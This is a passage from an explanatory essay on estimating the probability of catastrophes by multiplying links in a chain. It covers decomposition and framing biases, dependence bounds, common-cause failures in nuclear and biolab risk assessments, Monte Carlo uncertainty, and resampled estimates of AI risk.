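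Support theory therefore predicts opposite biases for the two ways of laying out an argument about catastrophe. Listing routes to catastrophe unpacks the catastrophe and makes it seem more likely, while listing the steps it requires unpacks safety, since any step could fail, and makes catastrophe seem less likely. Soares's list of conditions that are each enough for disaster would therefore push readers' estimates up, and Carlsmith's six premises would push them down, even if both described the same world. But readers may also follow Carlsmith's steps as a story, and the conjunction fallacy would then push their estimates up. Which bias is stronger probably depends on whether readers follow the steps as a story or look for ways they could fail.

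The last five links in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate look like a case of unpacking, since each covers one possible cause of delay. Together, their probabilities imply a 62% chance that at least one of these causes will delay transformative AI past 2043. People asked only whether anything would cause such a delay would probably give a lower probability. That would not prove that 62% is too high because, as Redelmeier and colleagues point out, a list can also remind people of real dangers they had overlooked.

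Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. Likewise, an analyst who lists five ways a link in a chain could fail should also list the ways it could hold. The Toronto result suggests that a plain yes-or-no question needs no further correction. However, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the probabilities people give to even two opposite answers can add up to more or less than 100%. It is therefore worth asking some people how likely a link is to hold and others how likely it is to fail.

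### When splitting a question improves the answer

Other experiments have tested whether splitting a question makes people more accurate. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 people questions such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. Some answered directly, and others estimated several parts of the question. Splitting helped, especially where people knew little. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic reached a similar conclusion in 1988.

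MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting a question improves estimates only for very large and unfamiliar numbers, for which people have little intuition. They first reexamined the 1988 data. On six problems with large answers and a lot of disagreement, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 99, and split estimates by a factor of 3. On five problems with smaller answers and less disagreement, splitting increased the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

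They then ran their own experiment with 280 people who answered advertisements in a student newspaper in Oregon. In this table, an error of 5 means answers were typically five times too high or too low.

| Problem | Correct answer | Error, direct | Error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
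| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Area of the United States in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

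Splitting improved five of the six large estimates and worsened three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large problems as roughly twentyfold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing the two gives a median improvement of about fourfold on the large problems and a median loss of about 1.5-fold on the small ones.

Splitting the question helped people avoid enormous errors, but it did not make precise answers more common. 9% of split estimates were within 10% of the truth, compared with 11% of direct ones. People were overconfident with both methods. Those who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be that close, and those who split the question expected 33%.

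Splitting did the most harm on the question about Argentine immigrants. People disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, so the parts were no easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts were not independent. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. A review of this research, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also identifies multiplication as especially sensitive to correlated errors. The dispute about laboratory pandemics is an extreme case, because Fouchier's estimates for both links were far below those of Lipsitch and Inglesby, and the two gaps multiplied.

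### Percentages and odds

People also have trouble with very small numbers. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death kill and underestimate how often common ones do. For the rarest events, the format in which people answer may affect their estimate more than anything they know.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed the public in connection with its forecasting tournament on existential risks. People gave far lower probabilities when they answered in odds than when they answered in percentages. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the difference at a factor of a million. An FRI employee, giving a personal view, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed opinions about the risks and superforecasters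 are more used to working with probabilities. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that even a thousandfold drop would make a massive difference.

A drop of that size would turn 1% into 1 in 100,000. Until someone measures the effect on experts, a small direct estimate from only one format deserves little trust. The format should matter much less for a link at 40%, because people can easily picture two cases out of five. Splitting a question can therefore help with small probabilities as it did with large quantities, by letting people avoid estimating the extreme number.

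Splitting a question into links works only if the probability of each link is moderate, and some of Fouchier's were around one in a million. Splitting can also make a tiny risk look too large. Someone who never goes below 10% for any link needs at least six links to reach one in a million, however strong the evidence of safety is. FRI has looked for better ways to ask about such risks. A commenter on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests asking for answers in the form "1 in x", or asking first for the order of magnitude and then for the exact figure.

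### From car accidents to catastrophes

The findings about inconsistent answers carry over to catastrophes fairly easily, because an analyst can detect inconsistency without waiting for the outcome. The forecasters in Istanbul, for example, had clearly contradicted one another before 1983 arrived. An analyst could run a similar test on Carlsmith's argument with seven groups of people. Six groups would each estimate the probability that a particular premise is the first to fail, and the seventh would estimate the probability that all six premises are true. The seven averages should add up to 100%. If they added up to 164%, as in Tel Aviv, the analyst would know that naming an outcome had inflated people's estimates of its probability. The effect may well differ in size, though. Tversky and Kahneman say that they designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages don't show how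 common such errors are elsewhere.

The results on accuracy are harder to apply to chain estimates. MacGregor and Armstrong asked subjects for quantities, such as the population of the United States, and multiplied the answers. The subjects never had to do the hardest part of a chain estimate, which is to imagine that several unlikely things have already happened and then judge the next one. As in these experiments, though, splitting a question probably helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

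When nobody knows the right answer, an analyst can't measure directly whether the whole question or its parts are easier to estimate. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend comparing how much people disagree, and using the direct estimates if they vary less than the split ones. In their own data on car accidents, the direct estimates did vary less, but the middle half ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million when the true number was 24.1 million. An analyst following the rule would have kept these estimates, which were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and discarded the split ones, which were wrong by a factor of 1.9. Experts who agree closely about the risk of a catastrophe could be making the same kind of shared mistake, and there is no known answer to check their estimates against.

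## Links that succeed or fail together

An analyst who takes each probability from a different expert will usually get marginal probabilities, like the dam engineers' figures for jammed gates and failed warnings. Those figures alone can't determine how often both happen in the same winter, but they do set limits on it. The limits show how far off the estimate could be if the analyst makes a wrong assumption about dependence.

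### What the separate figures allow

Suppose three experts give probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the three links of a chain. Out of 100 imagined futures, the first link fails in 20, the second in 30 and the third in 40. If these failures never overlap, at least one link fails in 90 futures and the chain holds in 10. If they overlap as much as possible, the first and second links fail only in futures where the third also fails, and the chain holds in 60. Given the experts' figures, the probability that the chain holds could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 60%. If the links are independent, it is the product of the three figures, 34%.

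For n links, whatever the dependence between them:

P(A1) + P(A2) + ... + P(An) − (n − 1) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest of P(A1), P(A2), ..., P(An)

When the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero.

| Separate probabilities | Lowest possible | Product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five links at 99% | 95% | 95.1% | 99% |
| Six links at 90% | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| Ten links at 80% | 0% | 11% | 80% |
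| The dam: 10%, 4.3% and 6% | 0% | 0.026% | 4.3% |
| Three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time | 0% | 0.0001% | 1% |

Dependence between links can matter more than any of the individual probabilities when the links are rare events, though it hardly matters when every link is nearly certain. For the dam, the true probability was 1%, which was well within the limits but almost forty times the product of the individual probabilities.

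When there are several routes to disaster, the chance that at least one leads there is at least the largest of their probabilities and at most their sum. For ten routes at 1% each, that chance is between 1% and 10%, and it is 9.6% if the routes are independent. Assuming independence therefore gives close to the highest possible estimate for a list of rare routes, but it can greatly underestimate the risk when disaster requires every failure in a chain of rare ones.

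### Shared circumstances

Links can be dependent without affecting one another. Suppose our three links have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 in half of all possible futures, and 0.65, 0.5 and 0.3 in the other half. The averages are still 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the experts' separate figures are correct. But the chance that all three links hold is 77% in the first half and 10% in the second, or 43% overall, compared with 34% from multiplying the averages.

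The chance that all three links fail rises too, from 2.4% under independence to 6.2%. Positive dependence makes both extremes more likely, because if one link holds, the others are more likely to hold, and likewise for failure. Multiplying the marginal probabilities therefore understates the risk of catastrophe when the links are premises of an argument for catastrophe, but overstates it when they are conditions that must all hold for survival.

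Safeguards are the most dangerous case, because an accident requires all of them to fail and designers add more of them to make the product of their failure probabilities small. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, describe an accident that needs three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 100, which gives a product of one in a million. Suppose these events are safeguard failures, and one in a hundred failures of the first safeguard has a cause that also disables the other two. All three would then fail from that shared cause once in 10,000 trials, making the accident about a hundred times as likely as the product suggests. An engineer who studied only the first safeguard would notice nothing unusual, because it would still fail 1% of the time.

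A common cause is a single fact or event, like this one, that makes several links succeed or fail together. It can also remove the chance to learn from smaller failures, because the first serious failure may be the accident itself. If the events are independent, each will have happened about 100 times by the time the chance of the accident reaches 1%, which takes 10,000 trials. (Lewis and colleagues write that the first two events would have occurred some 10,000 times, but that is the number of trials.)

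### The Reactor Safety Study

Lewis and his six colleagues were reviewing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took three years and involved 60 people. About 50 American plants of the relevant type were running, and none had ever had an accident that released much radioactivity, so Rasmussen could not estimate the risk by counting past accidents. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he planned instead to calculate and combine the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures. The study estimated an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year.

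Earlier safety analyses typically required a certain amount of backup equipment without considering what would happen if all of it failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead treated every failure as possible and used event trees and fault trees to give each one a probability.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. An event tree starts with a burst cooling pipe, which happens once in 1,000 years. It then branches according to whether the emergency cooling works. If the cooling fails 1% of the time, the branch that ends in a melted core has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. A fault tree supplies the 1% by working backwards from the failure of the cooling. The cooling fails if a valve sticks or if both pumps fail. The "or" and the "and" are called gates. At an "and" gate the analyst multiplies, and at an "or" gate the analyst adds, as long as the probabilities are small.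 If each pump fails 5% of the time and the valve sticks 0.75% of the time, then

0.05 × 0.05 + 0.0075 = 0.01

Dependence between failures raises the risk at the "and" gate. Suppose both pumps share a power supply, whose 1% failure rate accounts for a fifth of each pump's failures. Each pump still fails 5% of the time, but both fail together 1.2% of the time, instead of the 0.25% expected if they failed independently. The cooling then fails 1.9% of the time, and the risk of a melted core nearly doubles.

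Lewis and colleagues defend the trees themselves, which they call "just an implementation of logic". But a real reactor may have billions of possible paths, so analysts can include only some of them. Some events also don't fit a simple branch. A valve may leak instead of being open or shut, and a fire may be small or large.

### The square-root method

Rasmussen's team devoted an appendix to common causes of failure. They argued that an analyst should allow for these throughout the trees, because every component's failure rate is partly independent and partly due to causes it shares with other components. To quantify this, they used what Lewis and colleagues call the "square-root bounding model". They calculated one result assuming independence and another assuming a strong connection, then took the square root of the product.

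The reviewers most sharply criticise an example in which three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, all fail to enter a reactor. The figures imply that a single rod fails 1 time in 10,000.

| Model | Probability that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| The rods fail independently | 1 in a trillion |
| When one rod fails, there is a 1% chance that all three do | 1 in a million |
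| The study's answer (square root of the product) | 1 in a billion |
| Ordinary average of the two models | 1 in 2 million |

Lewis and colleagues write that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They consider the independent model so unrealistic that its result is useless even as a lower bound, and they see no reason why the truth should lie midway between the two models on a logarithmic scale. They round the ordinary average of the two results to one in a million, which is a thousand times the study's answer.

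Suppose the connected model has probability q of being correct, and the independent model is correct otherwise. The chance that all three rods fail is then almost exactly q × 1 in a million. The study's square root gives 1 in a billion, which implies that q is only 0.1%. Someone who thought q was even 10% would get 1 in 10 million. The square root also makes the reactor look much safer when it gains components that share the same weakness. With six rods and the same 1% chance that all fail together, the connected model still gives 1 in a million, but the independent model gives 1 in 10^24 and the square root gives 1 in 10^15, a million times lower than with three rods.

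The reviewers thought a later analysis by the Commission's staff was far better. It started from a record of the whole system instead of multiplying parts. Inspectors had once found the emergency shutdown system of a German reactor, built to an American design, unable to work during a test. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years. If the system had been out of order for two weeks before the test, the chance of finding it broken when needed would be about

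(1 / 659) × (2 / 52) = 0.006%

This is four or five times higher than the study's own figure for the system. An estimate based on a single failure is rough, but it includes every common cause at work in those reactors, even those nobody had thought of.

### What a fire showed

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final study came out, someone accidentally started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The fire disabled several safety systems that should have been independent. Safety rules required the builders to keep the cables of backup systems apart, so that a fire in one cable tray could not disable them all, but they had not done so. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, which kept the pressure low enough to add water. The only remaining source of water was a pump meant for another purpose and too small to be enough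 for long. The staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

The study did not treat fire as an important cause of accidents, but it included a separate analysis of the Browns Ferry fire, which put the chance that such a fire would melt the core at about 1 in 300. In the fire, the last four relief valves failed together after five and a half hours. The analysis modelled this failure as random, with an average time of five and a half hours. That implies a 63% chance that the valves would fail even earlier, and about a one in seven chance that they would last more than 11 hours. In fact, the valves worked by compressed air from a shared tank, and they failed because the tank ran out, not at random.

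Earthquakes raised the same difficulty. The study concluded that they added little risk, partly because two or more safety systems would have to fail before the core melted. It calculated the chance of a double failure by the square-root method, although an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. According to Lewis and colleagues, it also did not multiply that chance by the number of pairs of systems that could fail. Ten systems, for example, form 45 pairs. Hsieh and Okrent, using different assumptions, found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk.

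The reviewers' most useful criticism for anyone building a chain estimate is that the study selected the accident sequences that looked reasonably likely before it allowed for common causes. A common cause can make a sequence likely that otherwise looks negligible, but the study had already discarded such sequences. An analyst makes the same mistake by dropping a route to catastrophe because its marginal probabilities multiply to one in a billion. If those are three probabilities of 1 in 1,000, the true probability of the whole route could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

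Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the study's estimate of the overall risk of a melted core was too high or too low. Its treatment of common causes probably made the estimate too low. But the study also took little account of operators' ability to improvise, as they did at Browns Ferry, and often used the cautious values that regulators prefer, both of which would tend to make the estimate too high. The reviewers were sure only that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five in each direction, was too small. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that any optimism in the results amounted to less than a factor of four, and that they were more likely too pessimistic.

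The reviewers still considered the method sound and wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to use it more. One of them, von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to be confident that the chance of a core melting was much lower than the limit the accident record alone could establish. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared reactor accidents favourably with hurricanes and air crashes.

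### A laboratory in Kansas

More than thirty years later, reviewers found the same fault in another official estimate. The US Department of Homeland Security planned to build the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) in Manhattan, Kansas, to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island. Scientists at the new facility would study foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious disease of cattle and other livestock. Congress blocked spending on construction until the department had assessed the risk of the virus escaping and the National Research Council, an independent scientific body, had reviewed the assessment. The Council found fault with the first version, and Congress ordered a second. The Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) reviews the second version, and its closing chapter, *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*, compares the two.

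| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | An escape of the virus that causes an outbreak | An accidental release of the virus |
| Causes counted | The two riskiest scenarios | 142 events |
| Probability over 50 years | 70% | 0.11% |
| Equivalent yearly probability | 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Most likely causes | Contaminated objects and workers without respiratory protection | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

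The two assessments estimate different things, and adjusting for this only widens the gap between them. An outbreak from the laboratory requires a release, so the 2012 figures put the probability of an outbreak at no more than 0.11%. Including more scenarios could only have raised the 2010 estimate of 70%.

The gap is even larger for ordinary laboratory accidents. In the 2012 assessment, natural hazards were about 20 times more likely to cause a release than everyday operations, so everyday operations account for roughly 1/21 of the 0.11%, or 0.005% over fifty years. The 2010 estimate for two kinds of everyday accident was 70%, about 13,000 times as high.

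The National Research Council thinks that better building plans may explain some of the fall, but also finds that the 2012 assessment used questionable assumptions that made its figures too low. One was that all events were independent. The Council says this could have caused the assessment to seriously underestimate the total risk and rank its causes wrongly, but doesn't say how much of the gap comes from this assumption. The assessment also used very low rates of human error. For at least one kind of accident, it assumed that NBAF's workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories. The Council warns that multiplying several figures that are each ten or a hundred times too low can give a result that is too low by many orders of magnitude.

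The Council believes the 2012 figures for natural hazards are too high. The assessment measured earthquakes by a slow kind of shaking that does little harm to low buildings, so its estimate of the hazard's likelihood was perhaps 20 times too high. It also assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the available virus, however strong the building was. In effect, it assumed that every barrier would fail together, although the rest of the assessment treated failures as independent. A manager who relied on the resulting ranking of causes would spend money on stronger walls before training.

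It isn't obvious what would connect one worker's mistake with another's, but the Council mentions a possible common cause when it discusses money. High-containment laboratories are expensive to run, and a shortage of funds could affect equipment, staff and monitoring together. Suppose a release has to get past three barriers. In a well-run year, each fails 1% of the time. In a badly run year, each fails 10% of the time, and one year in ten is badly run. On average each barrier fails 1.9% of the time, and an analyst who multiplies that figure three times gets about 7 in a million. The correct calculation is

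0.9 × 0.01^3 + 0.1 × 0.1^3 = about 100 in a million

This is 15 times higher, and 99% of it comes from the badly run years. Improving the barriers in normal years would hardly change the risk, while preventing badly run years would nearly eliminate it.

The National Research Council doesn't offer a corrected probability. There are too few comparable laboratories to test the estimates against experience. The Council notes that neither assessment covered terrorism or deliberate release, so even without errors, both would have left out some of the risk.

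### Putting the dependence into the estimate

If the analyst can name the common cause, it should become a link of its own. Each expert then answers one question supposing that the cause is present and another supposing that it is absent:

P(all hold) = P(cause) × P(all hold given the cause) + P(no cause) × P(all hold given no cause)

In the Kansas example, the analyst would ask for each barrier's failure rate in good years and in bad years. Within each kind of year, the failures may be close enough to independent that the analyst can multiply the rates, even if the experts have never met. Some causes need more than two levels. For example, a small fire and a large one would damage very different amounts of equipment, which a single "fire" category would hide.

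Joint failures are easier to deal with when their possible causes are few and familiar. Lewis and colleagues list eight for reactors: fires, earthquakes, acts of violence, explosions and flying debris, large electrical failures, human error, floods, and storms. They would rather protect reactors directly against these causes than argue about how to calculate their effects. An analyst estimating the risk from a new technology can't expect such a complete list, and a formula with one common cause still treats everything else as independent.

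Sometimes one link directly affects another, as when Grossi's AI overseers stop being reliable because alignment has failed. The analyst then needs a conditional probability from someone who understands the connection. For two safeguards, the analyst can ask how many out of 100 failures of the first safeguard would also disable the second. People who maintain the equipment may be able to answer from repair records, even if they would struggle to estimate the chance that everything fails.

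The marginal probabilities can be used to check an expert's conditional estimate. In the dam example, a record storm comes in 100 winters out of 1,000 and the gates jam in 43. The gates can't jam in more than 43 of the storm winters, so an engineer who puts their chance of jamming in a record storm at 50% has contradicted one of the other figures. Even one conditional probability can narrow the range of possible probabilities for the whole chain. If an expert says that the second of the three links at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 has a probability of 0.8 when the first is true, then the first two are both true 64% of the time, and the lowest possible probability for the whole chain rises from 10% to 24%.

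When nobody can supply a conditional probability, the analyst can still report upper and lower bounds. Lewis and colleagues recommend this over a single number when data are scarce, but add that very wide bounds are useless. The modest assumption that no link becomes less likely when the earlier ones are true often narrows the bounds. The lowest possible value is then the product of the marginal probabilities, so an analyst who reports only the product is reporting the most favourable figure in the range. Under this assumption, the range for the three links is 34% to 60%. For three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, the chance that all three fail ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 under the same assumption.

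Whether a wide range is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose the town below the dam would build a second road out only if the chance of an unannounced flood in a given winter were above 5%. The three marginal figures put the chance at 4.3% or less, so the council can decide against the road without asking the engineers anything more. If the threshold were 0.5%, the range would include values on both sides of it, and the council would need more information. If the council relied on the product, 0.026%, it would wrongly decide not to build, since the true figure is 1%.

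## Carrying each source's uncertainty through to the result

Besides not knowing how the links depend on one another, an analyst is usually unsure of each link's probability. The storm record may be short, or two engineers may disagree about the gates. To see how much this uncertainty affects the result, analysts replace each probability with a distribution, a set of possible values with a weight for each. They then combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs.

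### How the simulation works

Suppose the evidence for the dam leaves two equally likely values for each link: 5% or 15% for the storm, 10% or 40% for the jammed gates, and 20% or 60% for the failed warning. These average 10%, 25% and 40%, the figures we used before. The simulation then has four steps:

1. Draw one value for each link at random, according to its distribution.
2. Multiply the drawn values and record the product.
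3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the average product, the median, and how often the product exceeds whatever level matters for the decision.

With so few values, we can list every outcome instead. The eight possible products are 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.9%, 1.2%, 1.2% and 3.6%. Their average is 1%, the same as the original estimate, although five of the eight are lower.

If the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. An analyst who has already multiplied the averages can therefore use the simulation to see how far off the estimate might be, but has no reason to change the estimate.

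That is no longer true when the doubts about different links are shared. The same engineer may have supplied two of the figures and be too cautious about both, or two links may depend on the same forecast of AI progress. Take two links that are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If they vary independently, the four possible products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, with an average of 0.25. If they move together, only 0.01 and 0.81 are possible, and the average is 0.41. In general,

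average of (X × Y) = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y

The covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities move together, is 0.16 here. For the dam, letting all three links vary together raises the estimate from 1% to 1.85%. This dependence is in the analyst's knowledge, so it can exist even when the events don't affect one another.

### Why an empty galaxy should not surprise us

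Much of this work follows an argument about the Fermi paradox. Our galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each should have produced many civilisations, yet we see no sign of any. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from using single numbers where the evidence supports only very wide distributions.

Sandberg and colleagues start with an invented example in which the probability of intelligent life at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives a probability of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 stars with intelligent life on average, and the chance of it having none would be 3.7 × 10^−44. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy had no intelligent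 life 21% of the time.

The average number of stars with intelligent life is still 100 in the simulation. But a few draws with very high products account for much of that average, and half of the draws give fewer than nine such stars. Some products are as low as one in 200 billion, and a galaxy with that probability per star has about a 61% chance of being empty.

For the real question, they used the Drake equation:

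N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The factors are the yearly rate of star formation, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per such star, the share of those where life begins, the share of those where intelligence develops, the share of intelligent civilisations that become detectable, and the number of years they remain detectable.

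They estimated the factors in two ways. First, they collected published estimates of each factor and combined them at random, so one draw might use one astronomer's figure for planets and another's for life. Second, they chose their own distributions to represent current scientific knowledge.

| | Published estimates, recombined | Their own distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Average N | 53 million | 27 million |
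| Median N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that N is below 1 | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

The second column depends heavily on how little they think anyone knows about the origin of life. Their distribution for the rate at which life begins has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor set to its most optimistic published value, they get a 41% chance that N is below 1. Recombining published estimates avoids that judgement, but a draw that mixes two researchers' figures can count a requirement for life twice or leave it out. This can happen because, as they acknowledge, researchers disagree about which requirements belong under habitable planets and which under the origin of life.

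The distributions also show which factor to reconsider when new evidence comes in. Accounting for the absence of visible aliens lowers their median for the origin of life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on how strongly that absence counts as evidence, but lowers the median lifetime of civilisations by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the absence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct.

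The method has such a large effect here because 100 billion stars share the same unknown probability. A chain estimate usually concerns a single event, whose probability is the average of the possible values. Repeated risks are more like the stars, because the same unknown probability applies each time. Suppose 30 laboratories work for ten years, and the chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The chance of at least one pandemic is 3% if the lower figure is right and 95% if the higher one is, or 49% overall. Applying the average of about 0.5% to all 300 laboratory-years would instead give 78%.

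### Carlsmith's premises, resampled

In 2022, a health economist applied the recombination method to Carlsmith's argument in an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. He surveyed 42 readers of forums that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He left out Carlsmith's first premise and the 2070 deadline, because the contest was about the risk once advanced AI exists. He also added a premise to exclude cases in which someone deliberately uses AI to cause extinction.

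Each of his 5,000 simulations picked one answer to each question at random, usually from different people, and multiplied them. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. He summarised them with the geometric mean of the odds. This means converting each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root, and converting the result back to a probability. The geometric mean came to 1.6%, far below the 18.7% he got from the survey without allowing for uncertainty.

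The ordinary average of the same simulations was about 9.6%, so the difference from 1.6% comes entirely from the choice of summary. Because he drew the answers independently, multiplying the average answers would have given about the same figure without any simulation.

Critics objected that the geometric mean is the wrong summary for someone deciding whether to bet. In one example, a player wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, with equal probability. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the player should act as if it were 25%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and a player relying on it would decline the bet.

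The critics are right about bets, and the same reasoning applies to deciding whether a precaution is worth taking, but other questions require different summaries.

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| Is this bet or precaution worth taking? | The ordinary average |
| Is the risk more likely to be above or below 3%? | The share of simulations on each side |
| How high might our estimate go if we learned more? | The upper end of the distribution |
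| What do several equally good forecasters jointly believe? | A pooling rule, for which some people favour the geometric mean of odds |

The economist replied that he cared more about the distribution than about any single summary of it. He argued that if we might be in either a low-risk or a high-risk world, we should spend more on finding out which, because the two call for different policies. That is a good reason to do research, but not to use a lower probability in the meantime. The survey also gave him a question to study, which was whether an AI that sought power would go on to disempower humanity. The answer to this question was one of those that best separated his low-risk simulations from his high-risk ones. The self-described experts put the probability at about three in four, and the others put it at about even odds.

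Recombining answers from different people also loses any tendency for one person to be optimistic or pessimistic across all the premises. A commenter imagined one person who gives 10% to all six premises and another who gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If each answer is instead drawn at random from either person, the average product is only 2.6%, because most sets of six contain several of the 10% answers.

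The survey shows a milder version of this. When the economist multiplied each respondent's own answers together, the ordinary average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, though some of the difference may come from people who skipped questions. He considered the discrepancy tolerable for such a rough estimate. How much it matters depends on why the answers are correlated. If pessimists give high answers because they share a view of how AI will develop, and that view may be right, the premises probably tend to be true together, and an analyst should keep each person's answers as a set. If they tend to give high numbers whatever the question, the correlation is a bias, and the analyst has reason to remove it.

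### Six steps to a model of AI misuse

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have since built a much more detailed version of this approach. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cyber attacks. Instead of the probability of one disaster, they estimate the expected damage per year:

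damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave as many as 560 possibilities, and the researchers chose nine to model.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors above, and divide the chance of success into steps that must all succeed.
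3. Estimate every factor for attackers without useful AI, from incident records and statistics, and have a specialist review the figures.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. They used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Fit a distribution to each answer and combine the distributions by simulation.

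They tested the review in the third step by giving one specialist twelve probabilities, three of them falsified. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of past incidents.

The fifth step links test results to probabilities. Murray and four co-authors tried it on a small scale in March 2025, using one benchmark and one factor. An expert looks at a test task and estimates how likely a given step is to succeed if that task is the hardest the AI can solve. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve, which the researchers can use to convert any new model's score into a probability. The expert has to infer from a test task what else a model that can solve it could do, and the tasks don't cover every skill that the steps require.

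### The Bayesian network

Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network for the sixth step. This is a diagram in which each quantity is a node, with arrows to the quantities it directly affects. The benchmark score has arrows to the steps that depend on it, so a more capable model can raise several of them at once. Any other common cause, such as an attacker's skill, can have its own node.

An expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The researchers fit a curve to these answers because Murray and colleagues expect experts to give the most likely value, which may differ from the average. For quantities such as attempts per year, the average is

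(lower limit + 4 × most likely value + upper limit) / 6

If the most likely value is 10 and the fitted limits are 5 and 45, the average is 15. Multiplying the most likely values would therefore give too low a result whenever the distributions extend further above those values than below them.

Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. This keeps an optimist's answers together, which the 2022 resampling did not. But the draws for a single expert are still independent once the benchmark score is fixed, so the simulation can't represent an expert who would be wrong about several steps for the same reason. Murray and colleagues also don't account for the fact that a higher success rate tends to attract more attackers. Suppose each attacker makes one attempt, and there is an equal chance of 50 attackers with a 1% success rate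 or 150 with a 5% rate. The expected number of successes is 4, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives 3.

Murray and colleagues also simplify the conditions by asking experts to suppose only that the previous step succeeded. They argue that this gives the same overall probability as supposing that every earlier step did. That is true if the previous step can't succeed without the earlier ones, which is often the case in an attack, but it isn't true in general. At the dam, the gates jam in 25 winters with a record storm and 18 without. The warning fails in 10 of those 25 winters. If it fails in only one of the other 18, an expert who supposes only that the gates have jammed would put the chance of a failed warning at 26%, not 40%, and the final estimate would fall from 1% to 0.64%.

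### Nine experts and a language model

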